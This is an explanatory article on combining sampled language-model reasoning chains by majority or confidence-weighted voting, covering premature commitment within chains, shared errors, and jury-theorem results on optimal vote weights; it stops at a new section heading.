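# Weighting sampled reasoning chains by confidence: when it makes language-model answers more reliable and when it amplifies shared errors

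## How a model samples several chains and combines their answers

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It usually makes each choice partly at random, so it can answer the same hard question differently on two runs. Researchers therefore run the model many times and keep the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named this procedure self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and found that it was more accurate than a single answer on a range of arithmetic and commonsense tests.

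Confidence-weighted voting weights each run's answer by how reliable the run looks, so two runs that look reliable can outvote three that don't. Its value depends on whether the weighting keeps a model from settling too early on a wrong answer, and on what happens when most of the runs make the same mistake.

Commercial systems already use related methods. *HeavySkill* (2026) lists Gemini and Kimi K2 among the systems with a "heavy thinking" mode. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes a Google-internal version of Gemini Deep Think that explores several proof branches at once and combines them before it answers.

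### How one chain comes about

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text. The longer text becomes the input for the next prediction. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four tokens. After "So long and thanks for", the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08.

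The simplest way to pick a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. It is deterministic, so the same prompt gives the same text every time and there is nothing to vote on. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The temperature, a number that divides the scores before they are converted into probabilities, controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. Here is the same example at four temperatures.

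| Next token | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

At a temperature near zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, and at 10 it is close to choosing tokens at random. Voting experiments tend to use values in between. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model, and *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) uses 0.6 by default, with cut-offs that exclude the least likely tokens.

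Each token depends on the earlier ones, so an error in the second line of a solution influences everything after it. The model can write that the line was wrong and start over, but it cannot delete the line.

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The textbook chapter *Post-training* describes a version in which the prompt contains a few worked examples for the model to imitate. If asked how many cars are in a lot that held three before two more arrived, the model writes that there were three cars, that two more arrived, and that 3 + 2 = 5 before answering. Reasoning models don't need such examples. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) explains that developers train them to generate a chain of thought first, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. According to *Think Less, Locally* (2026), the chain of a model such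 as DeepSeek-R1 includes hypotheses, calculations, revisions and checks. Reasoning models became mainstream after January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

From here on, a chain means one sampled run of written reasoning that ends in a final answer. Single-sample accuracy is the probability that one chain ends in the correct answer, either for a given question or averaged over a test.

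Chains also come with numbers attached. Every token had some probability at the moment the model picked it, and the logarithm of that probability is the token's log-probability: 0 for a certain token, about −0.69 for one with even odds. Adding these up over a text gives the log-probability of the whole text, as OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for developers, sets out. For long chains the sum is a poor yardstick. A chain of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a total probability of roughly 5 × 10⁻²³, while a chain of 500 such tokens comes out more than a hundred billion times likelier, merely for being shorter. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried the version that averages over the K tokens of the chain:

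$$P = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(t_k \mid \text{prompt, question}, t_1,\ldots,t_{k-1})\right)$$

Both chains now score 0.95.

The score measures how predictable the text was to the model, and predictable text can be wrong. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model assigned 99.59% probability to "true" when asked whether an article about Ada Lovelace contained enough information to answer a question that the article only partly covers. Log-probabilities are also not always available. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", although one user there still obtained some from GPT-5.1. When a provider withholds them, the weights need another source.

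### Counting votes and weighing them

Suppose a system has sampled m chains independently, and chain i ended in the answer aᵢ. The majority vote returns

$$\hat a_{\text{majority}} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

The bracket is 1 when chain i gave answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the chains that gave a, and "arg max" picks the answer with the largest count. Although this is called a "majority" vote, three chains out of ten are enough to win if no other answer has more than two. The agreement is the share of chains that gave the winning answer.

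The weighted vote multiplies each chain's vote by a weight wᵢ:

$$\hat a_{\text{weighted}} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]\; w_i$$

The two formulas, as printed in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026), differ only in the weight. The weight comes from a confidence signal, which is any number used to estimate whether a chain is right. Examples are the averaged token probability above, the model's own rating of its work, and the stability of a chain's answer when the model regenerates part of the reasoning.

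Suppose five chains answer A, A, A, B and B, with confidences 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8. A majority vote returns A with 60% agreement. A confidence-weighted vote returns B, because B's confidences total 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 and A's total 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.0. Weighting corrects the majority's error if B is right, but if A is right, it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one because two chains were confidently mistaken. We can't tell which has happened from the confidences alone. Whether weighting is likely to help depends on whether high confidence tends to go with correct chains on this particular question.

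The scale of the weights matters too. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, rescale the raw confidences before the vote:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(c_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(c_j/T)}$$

Here cᵢ is the raw confidence of chain i, and T is a temperature, separate from the sampling temperature. A very large T makes the weights nearly equal, which reproduces the majority vote. As T approaches zero, the most confident chain determines the answer. In the five-chain example, T = 1 still returns B, by 0.53 to 0.47, but T = 2 returns A, by 0.54 to 0.46. The answer can therefore depend on T, which someone has to tune.

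Reversals like this one are uncommon in practice. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared seven weighting methods with the majority vote and found that they gave the same answer in 98.5% of cases. There is still room to improve on the majority vote. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, HeavySkill reports a single-sample accuracy of 55.7% for the small open model Qwen3-8B and 68.3% for a majority vote over four chains. At least one sampled chain was right on 83.3% of the problems. Some of the difference between the last two figures must come from problems where a chain reached the right answer but the vote did not select it.

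Neither a majority vote nor a confidence-weighted vote can return an answer that no chain gave. If all the chains give the same answer, the weights have no effect. A shared error occurs when many chains, or several different models, reach the same wrong answer. Sampling more chains does not fix this, because the majority vote only converges on the answer the model gives most often, which can be wrong.

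### Two ways to settle too early

"Premature commitment" can refer to something inside one chain or to a decision by the system that collects the chains.

Premature commitment within a chain means that the answer is fixed before the reasoning supports it. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, tests for this by cutting each wrong chain at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its length and scoring the answer options at every cut. It counts the commitment as premature if the chain's final wrong answer was already in the lead by the halfway mark and stayed there. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that answers from several families of reasoning models often become stable well before the written reasoning stops. That alone is not a fault, since a chain can also settle early on the right answer.

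A system commits prematurely when it accepts an answer from too few chains. Taubenfeld and colleagues give a simple case with two possible answers, where the model picks the correct one 60% of the time. A majority vote over five chains is then right about 68% of the time, and reaching 90% takes some 40 chains, so stopping at three because two agree is premature. Some methods sample chains one at a time and stop only once they have enough statistical confidence in the leading answer. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses one of these methods as a baseline.

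Voting addresses the problem of too few chains by drawing more of them. Good weights can reduce the number needed. In the two-answer case, fewer than ten chains would reach 90% accuracy if correct chains carried twice the weight of wrong ones.

Voting does not change the reasoning within a chain. It can correct for a chain that settled early on a wrong answer, provided the other chains did not settle on the same one. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports a severe failure of this condition on a question about whether to walk or drive, where driving is correct. Of 200 sampled runs, 184 chose walking and 10 chose driving. In a single vote over all the runs, each correct run would need more than eighteen times the weight of a wrong one for driving to win.

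### What a confidence signal has to get right

A signal is calibrated if its scores match how often answers are correct, so about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. Calibration is measured across many questions, and a calibrated signal can still be useless in a vote.

In a thought experiment by Taubenfeld and colleagues, a model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A confidence signal assigns 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. The signal is perfectly calibrated, but it gives all the chains for any one question the same weight, so the weighted vote is the same as a majority vote.

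Voting needs within-question discrimination. This can be measured by pairing each correct chain with each wrong chain for the same question and counting how often the correct one has the higher confidence. The five-chain example has six such pairs, and the signal scores 100% if B is the right answer and zero if A is.

Many papers instead report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the signal ranks a random correct item above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything lower means the signal tends to rank wrong items above correct ones. Althoubi notes that reversing a signal's sign turns an AUROC of 0.72 into 0.28. The two items usually come from different questions. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the useless signal in the thought experiment has an AUROC of 0.95,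 because most correct answers are to easy questions and most wrong ones are to hard questions. Its within-question discrimination is zero because it never ranks one chain above another for the same question. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a signal will improve a vote, though the signal may be a good guide to which questions a person should check.

### The benchmarks, and answers that can be matched

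Much of the evidence on voting comes from five test sets. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems. MATH contains harder problems, and studies often use a 500-problem subset called MATH-500. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions with four options each. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, including science and history, with up to ten options per question.

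The answer format affects how strongly agreement between chains suggests that an answer is correct. Two chains that guess blindly among the wrong options will agree one time in three on a four-option question, one in nine with ten options, and about one in a thousand on AIME. Real errors are not blind guesses, but chains are still much more likely to share a wrong answer by chance on GPQA Diamond, which has four options, than on AIME.

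All five have short answers that a program can compare, and voting depends on this. Wang and colleagues' program took whatever followed the words "The answer is" as the answer. Althoubi compares numbers as numbers and options by their letter. If one chain writes 0.5 and another writes 1/2, a count that compares only the text splits their vote. Before Althoubi removed responses that matched no offered option, one model appeared to give 20 different answers on a benchmark with four options. Proofs and essays are harder to compare, because two sound proofs of the same theorem may have almost no sentences in common. Wang and colleagues suggest that voting could extend to open-ended text, given a good way to measure whether two texts agree or contradict each other.

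## Evidence that single chains settle on an answer too early

The text of a chain does not reliably show when its answer became fixed. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, often kept questioning and rechecking its answer in writing long after the answer had stopped changing. To find when an answer stops changing, researchers interrupt the chain and make the model answer immediately.

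### Interrupting a chain

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, did this with a truncation probe, which has four steps:

1. The model writes its whole chain, and the researchers record the final answer.
2. They cut the chain at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of its length, which makes eleven cuts.
3. At each cut they prompt the model to state its final answer at once, and repeat this several times.
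4. They record what share of these forced answers match the final answer from step 1.

At the 0% cut the model has only the question to go on. Suppose the shares run 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and climb from there to 1. Then the reasoning did move the model towards its answer. If they start at 0.95 and stay there, the model would almost always have given the same answer with no reasoning at all. Whether the answer is right plays no part, because the comparison is with the model's own final answer. (Regenerating from a cut chain can also supply a weight for a vote, but here the only aim is to see when the answer settles.)

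How often a chain's answer is settled from the start depends heavily on the task. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence, using four sizes of the open model Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b at two levels of reasoning effort. The answer never changed between the empty chain and the full one in 50 to 68% of cases on four-option multiple-choice questions, 8 to 31% on questions with numeric answers, and 87 to 99% on tasks where the model only had to pick a software tool. Their main finding, that answers change in only 32% of queries for the smallest Qwen3 model, therefore depends a good deal on the tool task. Some of the gap between multiple-choice and numeric questions also arises because answers often match by chance when there are only four options.

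How early a model settles on an answer also depends on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b with forced answers and with small classifiers that predict the final answer from a model's internal activity. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mostly test recall, both methods predicted the final answer well from the start of the chain, long before a second model reading the text could tell which answer was coming. On the harder GPQA Diamond, both started out much less accurate and improved gradually as the reasoning went on. Small models rely on their reasoning even more when doing arithmetic. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters had the right answer after the first step in under 5% of the GSM8K chains that ended correctly.

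When reasoning does make a difference, the model tends to settle on its answer abruptly. Scalena and colleagues discarded chains whose reasoning added little, and in most of the rest a single sentence took the model from no firm answer to its final one. That sentence came 13 to 23% of the way through the chain in Google's gemma-4-26B and 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. When they changed 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains up to the decisive sentence, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. The model's confidence also stays high from that sentence on, which is one reason a confidence score taken at the final answer may not separate good chains from bad ones well.

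Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning shows what it would say if it stopped there, which can differ from the answer it would reach by continuing. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, showed this in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. At 90 points where the model already held the right answer, they inserted a false correction into its reasoning, naming a wrong answer as the right one. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it kept reasoning, compared with 94.4% without the false correction. The immediate answers alone would have suggested a change of mind that usually didn't last.

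Without any tampering, this model seldom moved away from a right answer. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points in its reasoning where it had the right answer and continued the chain four times from each. All four continuations kept the answer at 348 of those points, and accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

### Early confidence and flawed reasoning

Gai and colleagues asked whether chains that settle early also contain worse reasoning. For each chain, they computed the Spearman rank correlation between the position of the cut and the share of matching answers. This correlation is 1 if the share rises at every cut and near 0 if there is no upward trend. They called a chain prematurely confident if the correlation was below 0.4 and progressively confident otherwise.

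This measure uses only the order of the shares, so a chain whose shares rise from 0.95 to 1.00 in eleven small steps counts as progressive, although its reasoning hardly changed. Gai and colleagues therefore tried a second measure that weighs early agreement against late agreement, and it put more than 87% of chains in the same group.

The chains came from two open models with 32 billion parameters each. OpenAI's o3-mini then split each chain into single statements and checked each statement against the question and the statements before it. The four tests were CSQA (commonsense questions), LSAT (questions from the Law School Admission Test), GPQA and MuSR (multi-step reasoning).

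| Test | Flaws per chain, prematurely confident | Flaws per chain, progressively confident | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.47 | 0.17 | 2.8 |
| LSAT | 5.84 | 4.36 | 1.3 |
| GPQA | 2.78 | 2.50 | 1.1 |
| MuSR | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.1 |

The difference is large on CSQA and small on GPQA and MuSR. The 0.4 cut-off gives the largest gap. At 0.8, the prematurely confident chains on CSQA have 0.24 flaws each, against 0.17 to 0.19 for the others. Gai and colleagues report that the pattern holds at every cut-off from 0.4 to 0.8 on three of the tests, which do not include MuSR.

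Wrong answers tend to come with bad reasoning, so Gai and colleagues checked whether the measure was only picking out wrong answers by repeating the comparison on correctly answered questions alone. On CSQA, with the cut-off at 0.5, 12.5% of the prematurely confident chains had at least one flaw, against 3.7% of the others. Flaws and wrong answers do not always occur together. On MuSR, 67.2% of the correct answers came with at least one flaw, and 18.7% of the wrong ones came with none.

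I would be more comfortable with these counts if the flaw-finding were less noisy.

A model, o3-mini, judged whether the chains were flawed, and the example that Gai and colleagues print is doubtful. The question asks which idea James would dislike. The chain says he would probably favour option D and then answers A, which they count as a contradiction. As printed, the two steps are consistent, because an idea James favours is a poor answer to a question about what he dislikes. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, agreed with o3-mini in 83.8% of cases on whether a CSQA chain had any flaw, and it found the same difference between the groups.

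### Training against early confidence

Gai and colleagues also tried to train the habit away. They started from a standard form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several chains per question and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. To each chain's score relative to the group, Aᵢ, they added a term based on six cuts:

$$\tilde A_i = A_i - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k\, c_{i,k}, \qquad w = (0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.3,\ -0.5)$$

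During training, c is the share of ten forced answers at cut k that match the correct answer, rather than the model's own answer as before. The weight of the term is η. A chain whose shares climb evenly from 0 to 1 has a sum of −0.70, which raises its score, while a chain that is right at every cut has a sum of zero. The method therefore favours chains that reach the answer gradually over chains that have it from the start.

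The largest gain came on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target by doing arithmetic on given numbers. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 19.1% to 61.1% on a hard version and from 79.2% to 81.4% on an easy one. Early confidence does not explain all of the 42-point gain, because the extra term also rewards chains that reach the right answer but then end on a wrong one. When Gai and colleagues applied the term only to correct chains, the gain was 24 points.

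Elsewhere the effects are smaller. On a science question set, three sizes of Qwen3 gained between 2.9 and 5.8 points. On AIME 2025, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 13 of the 30 problems (43.3%) in at least one of 64 attempts, up from 11 (36.7%). A vote over the same attempts would not necessarily have picked the correct answers.

### How a bad start shapes the rest of a chain

The harmful case is a chain that settles early on a wrong answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* measures how often this happens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. On average across five sets of multiple-choice questions, 33.8% of the wrong chains had settled on their wrong option by the midpoint. Before any reasoning, the correct option had a slightly higher average score than the wrong one, 0.285 against 0.268. A quarter of the way through, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266,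 and it stayed ahead to the end. The study looked only at wrong chains, so it doesn't show whether right ones settle any later. The 33.8% figure also means that about two thirds of the wrong chains went wrong in some other way.

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues sampled 64 chains for each of 60 AIME problems and forced the model to answer right after the first step. With a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, chains whose first-step answer was correct ended correctly 79.7% of the time, compared with 39.7% for the others. The gap persisted when the researchers grouped problems by difficulty, with figures of 56.7% and 14.0% on the hardest group, though part of the overall gap could come from easy problems producing both good first steps and good endings.

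They then changed the first step directly. They took the model's own correct conclusion, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and put the rest at the start of a new chain. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or by 10 wherever it still appeared. The 7-billion-parameter model reached the correct answer in 94.8% of chains with the correct opening and 28.5% with the altered one. Larger models recovered more often. Qwen3-235B fell from 100% to 78.7%.

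The timing of an error seems to matter. The smallest model in this experiment is also the one Zhou and colleagues misled with false corrections, and it recovered from those almost every time. In this experiment, it reached the correct answer in only 64.4% of chains with an altered opening step, compared with 95.4% with a sound one. The problems were harder here, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they fit the idea that a model resists a late error better than an early one.

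*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result on grid puzzles that need a consistent solution across the whole board. A model labeled 455 failed chains from DeepSeek V3.2 and found premature commitment in 32% of them, meaning that the chain adopted a provably wrong position and stuck with it for at least three steps. To test whether this caused the failures, the researchers started fresh chains from a partial solution that was either correct or wrong from the first move. The wrong start lowered accuracy by 20.8 points on Bridges, a puzzle about connecting islands, and by 11.3 points on Undead, a puzzle about lines of sight. Repeating the same reasoning was about as common in failed chains (33%), but inserting it did no measurable harm. None of the eleven prompts they tried, including some that asked for planning or showed how to recover from a mistake, significantly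 improved results on the hard Bridges puzzles.

The question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash can lead most or all of a model's reasoning chains to settle early on the wrong answer. Someone first noticed the error in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *Committed Before Reasoning* describes a replication on the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Under five different system prompts, with extended reasoning on or off, 85 to 100% of the sampled runs wrongly recommended walking.

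In the first attempt at this replication, which had a limit of 1,024 tokens per run, extended reasoning appeared to help because the share of wrong answers fell to between 45 and 95%. Most of the apparent improvement came from runs that reached the limit in the middle of their reasoning and so had no answer to score. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the improvement vanished. The experiment covers one model and one question, but the same artefact could affect any study that compares long chains with short ones.

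### The lock-in model

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, turn early settling into a simple model. A chain starts by drawing a hypothesis h₀ about the answer, and every later token depends on it:

$$h_0 \sim P(\cdot \mid q), \qquad R_t \sim P(\cdot \mid q, h_0, R_1, \ldots, R_{t-1})$$

Here q is the question and Rₜ is the t-th token of reasoning. The model is more likely to write text that supports h₀ than text that contradicts it, so the chain becomes more consistent as it gets longer. The model's stated confidence also rises, even though whether the answer is right was already decided when the model drew h₀.

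Suppose 40% of chains start from a wrong hypothesis and their confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as they get longer. If the right chains' confidence matches their accuracy, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

This is an idealisation, and Hiremath and Hiremath say that real models can revise a hypothesis midway. Their data do little to support the idealisation. They asked Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions, with four lengths of reasoning and three runs each. They also tested a larger model, but only without reasoning. Only 574 of the 1,368 responses were in a form they could score.

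Under the model, calibration error, the average distance between confidence and accuracy, should first fall with more reasoning and then rise. For Llama-3.1-8B it instead rose from 0.044 without reasoning to 0.104, then fell to 0.050 and finally 0.015. Accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, and overconfidence halved. The figures are also inconsistent, because calibration error as the paper defines it can't be smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy, yet without reasoning the paper reports a calibration error of 0.044 and a gap of 0.49.

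The assumption that chains never leave their first guess is still useful as a limiting case. If it were true, a majority vote over ten sampled chains would return the most common of their first guesses. Confidence would rise in right and wrong chains alike, so weighting the votes by it would not help.

### Asking again, with or without the earlier answers

A model whose chain has settled on a wrong answer might do better on a second attempt, which can be sampled in parallel or sequentially. Parallel sampling draws every chain from the question alone, as the voting methods do, while sequential sampling shows the model its earlier solutions and asks for another. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) compared the two on AIME 2025 and a set of programming problems, using Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and models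 distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They found that sequential sampling did worse, even though it gives the model more information.

The researchers first suspected that voting explained the gap, since parallel sampling combines its answers while sequential sampling keeps only the last one. But adding a majority vote to sequential sampling did not close the gap, and neither did using a perfect judge to pick the best answer. They next suspected that the longer input in sequential sampling was responsible. But when they put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of the programming problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash still solved between 61 and 63% of them in a single attempt.

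The remaining explanation was a lack of variety. Gu and colleagues measured how similar the solutions to each problem were, on a scale where 1 means the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash's solutions to the programming problems averaged 0.877 when generated in parallel and 0.966 when the model saw all its earlier solutions. The model also reasoned less as it saw more of its own work.

One AIME problem is to count the triples of numbers whose cubes sum to a multiple of 3⁷, then find the remainder when that count is divided by 1,000. In its seventh solution, Qwen3-14B assumed that such sums spread evenly over the possible remainders, and got 147. Its eighth solution repeated the argument almost word for word and gave 147 again, but the correct answer is 735.

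Sequential sampling does better when something outside the model prompts it to change its approach. When Gu and colleagues supplied the errors from a complete set of tests, sequential sampling matched parallel sampling for two of three models. *ReAPO* (2026) describes a small model that retried AIME problems after a checker marked its first attempt wrong. Parallel sampling was slightly better with few attempts, but at large budgets the retries needed about 1.7 times fewer responses to reach the same success rate. In *The Road Less Traveled* (2025), the model drafts different methods one after another before it writes any solution, which gives more variety than parallel sampling. Ordinary voting uses neither a checker nor a list of methods.

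Parallel chains are generated separately, but by the same model and from the same question. Scalena and colleagues compared the provisional answers that gpt-oss-20b produced before its final one. On MATH-500, the median overlap between two independent chains for the same problem was 0.71, where 1 means identical sets. Some of the shared answers may be ordinary intermediate results that any sound solution would include.

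Separate chains also repeat final answers. Zhou and colleagues ran eight chains on each of 367 problems and counted the chains that reached a right answer but did not finish with it. The ten problems with the most such chains accounted for 40% of them. After ordinary training on hard Countdown puzzles, Gai and colleagues' model solved 19.1% of the puzzles in one attempt and only 24.0% in at least one of 128 attempts. If each attempt had a 19.1% chance on every puzzle, 128 attempts would have solved nearly all of them.

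In the experiment by Liao and colleagues, the 64 chains were either all right or all wrong on 22 of the 60 AIME problems, so no weighting of their answers could have changed the outcome. New samples can help only on the other 38 problems, where some chains settle on the right answer and others do not.

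## What theory says about votes and weights

When a model's chains disagree, as they did on those 38 problems, a system has to decide which answer to return. The theory of that decision goes back at least to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how often a majority of fallible voters reaches the right verdict.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of people, N, vote on a question with two possible answers. Each person is right with probability p, and whether one is right has no bearing on whether another is. The majority is right when at least m = (N + 1)/2 people are, which happens with probability

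$$P_N = \sum_{h=m}^{N} \binom{N}{h}\, p^h (1-p)^{N-h}$$

*Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) states the theorem for every value of p. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy rises towards 1 if p is above one half, falls towards 0 if p is below one half, and stays the same if p is exactly one half. The two-answer case from Taubenfeld and colleagues has p = 0.6, so sampling more chains makes the majority more accurate. With p = 0.4, a majority vote among five voters is right only 32% of the time, and among 41 voters only 10%.

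The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sketches the short proof that accuracy approaches 1. As the group grows, the share of voters who are right settles near p, by the law of large numbers. If p is 0.6, about 60% of a large group is right, so the majority is right. By the same argument, if p is 0.4, only about 40% is right and the majority is wrong.

Real voters are rarely independent. According to the encyclopedia entry, a secret ballot does not make jurors independent, because even those who never speak to each other have heard the same witnesses. If a witness lied convincingly, many jurors will be wrong together.

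### Weights for voters of unequal accuracy

Condorcet assumes that all voters are equally accurate. Shapley and Grofman consider a group of five in which two voters are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A majority vote of all five is right only 87.7% of the time, less often than one strong voter alone, because the three weak voters can overrule the two strong ones. If each strong voter has a weight of 1/3 and each weak voter 1/9, accuracy rises to 92.7%. Under these weights, the two strong voters decide whenever they agree, and the weak voters decide only when the strong ones disagree.

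The best possible weight for a voter with accuracy pᵢ is the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right:

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Shapley and Grofman credit this to a 1979 proof by Shapley and to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. It follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely beforehand. A vote for A from voter i is pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) times as likely if A is correct as if B is correct. Because the votes are independent, these ratios multiply:

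$$\frac{P(\text{votes} \mid A)}{P(\text{votes} \mid B)} = \prod_{i \text{ voted } A} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;\prod_{i \text{ voted } B} \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so A is more likely to be correct when its voters' log-odds add up to more than those of B's voters. A voter with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20 and one with 60% accuracy has a weight of 0.41, so three weaker voters (1.22 in total) cannot outvote one stronger voter. A voter's weight depends only on that voter's accuracy.

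Weights can be quite wrong and still beat a majority vote. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2022), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, take five voters with accuracies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The best weights give the last voter more weight than the other four combined and reach an accuracy of 90%, while a majority vote reaches 82%. They then let a poor judge of ability set the weights, who believes the best voter is right 58% of the time and the weakest 52%. The vote is still right 89.8% of the time, because the judge ranks the voters correctly and the outcome changes only when the weights change which groups of voters can outvote the rest. With five voters there are only seven weighted rules, not counting swaps between voters. This may partly explain why the seven weighting methods in Althoubi's comparison almost always gave the same answer as the majority vote.

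A voter who is usually wrong is also useful, provided someone knows it. Below an accuracy of one half the log-odds are negative, so the vote counts against the answer it names. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, a study of panels of AI judges, puts this in the form of a limit on the chance of error for K independent voters with log-odds weights:

$$P(\text{error}) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k\right), \qquad C_k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1-(2p_k-1)^2\right)$$

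A judge's contribution to the sum depends only on how far pₖ is from one half. A judge who is right 30% of the time contributes 0.087, the same as one who is right 70% of the time.

Most benchmarks have more than two options. For K options, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that the best weight is

$$w_i = \log\frac{(K-1)\,x_i}{1-x_i}$$

where xᵢ is the voter's accuracy. No rule of any kind does better on average, if the votes are independent once the correct answer is fixed and someone has shuffled the option labels. The weight is zero for a voter at chance level, 1/K. A voter who is right 40% of the time therefore gets a weight of −0.41 on two-option questions and +0.69 on four-option questions, where chance is 25%.

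These weights require knowing each voter's accuracy, which usually means having a set of questions with known answers. Ai and colleagues instead estimate accuracy from how often models agree. On two-option questions, two independent models with accuracies x and y agree with probability xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). With several models, there are enough agreement rates to solve for the accuracies. Ai and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no accuracies, called inverse surprising popularity. It subtracts from each option's vote count the votes that the models' usual patterns of agreement would predict for that option if the other models had answered differently.

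They tested both on GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The three tasks were predicting which of two responses people prefer (UltraFeedback), answering four-option exam questions (MMLU), and predicting which women will drop out of a telephone health programme run by the non-profit ARMMAN. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Majority vote | Inverse surprising popularity | Estimated log-odds weights | Best single model |
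|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| MMLU | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| ARMMAN | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

Weighting the votes improves accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points over a majority vote. On MMLU, the best single model beats every way of combining the four models, but identifying that model requires an answer key. When Ai and colleagues added a weaker model from each of the four families, accuracy on MMLU fell from 89.3% to 87.2% for the majority vote and to about 88.5% for the weighted votes.

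Shared errors are the weak point of this method, because two models that make the same mistakes agree more often than their accuracy warrants and so seem more accurate than they are. Ai and colleagues selected 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. On these questions the majority vote was right 17.2% of the time and the weighted vote 24.8%, a larger gain than on the full test, but the weighted vote still got most of them wrong.

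### When every vote comes from one model

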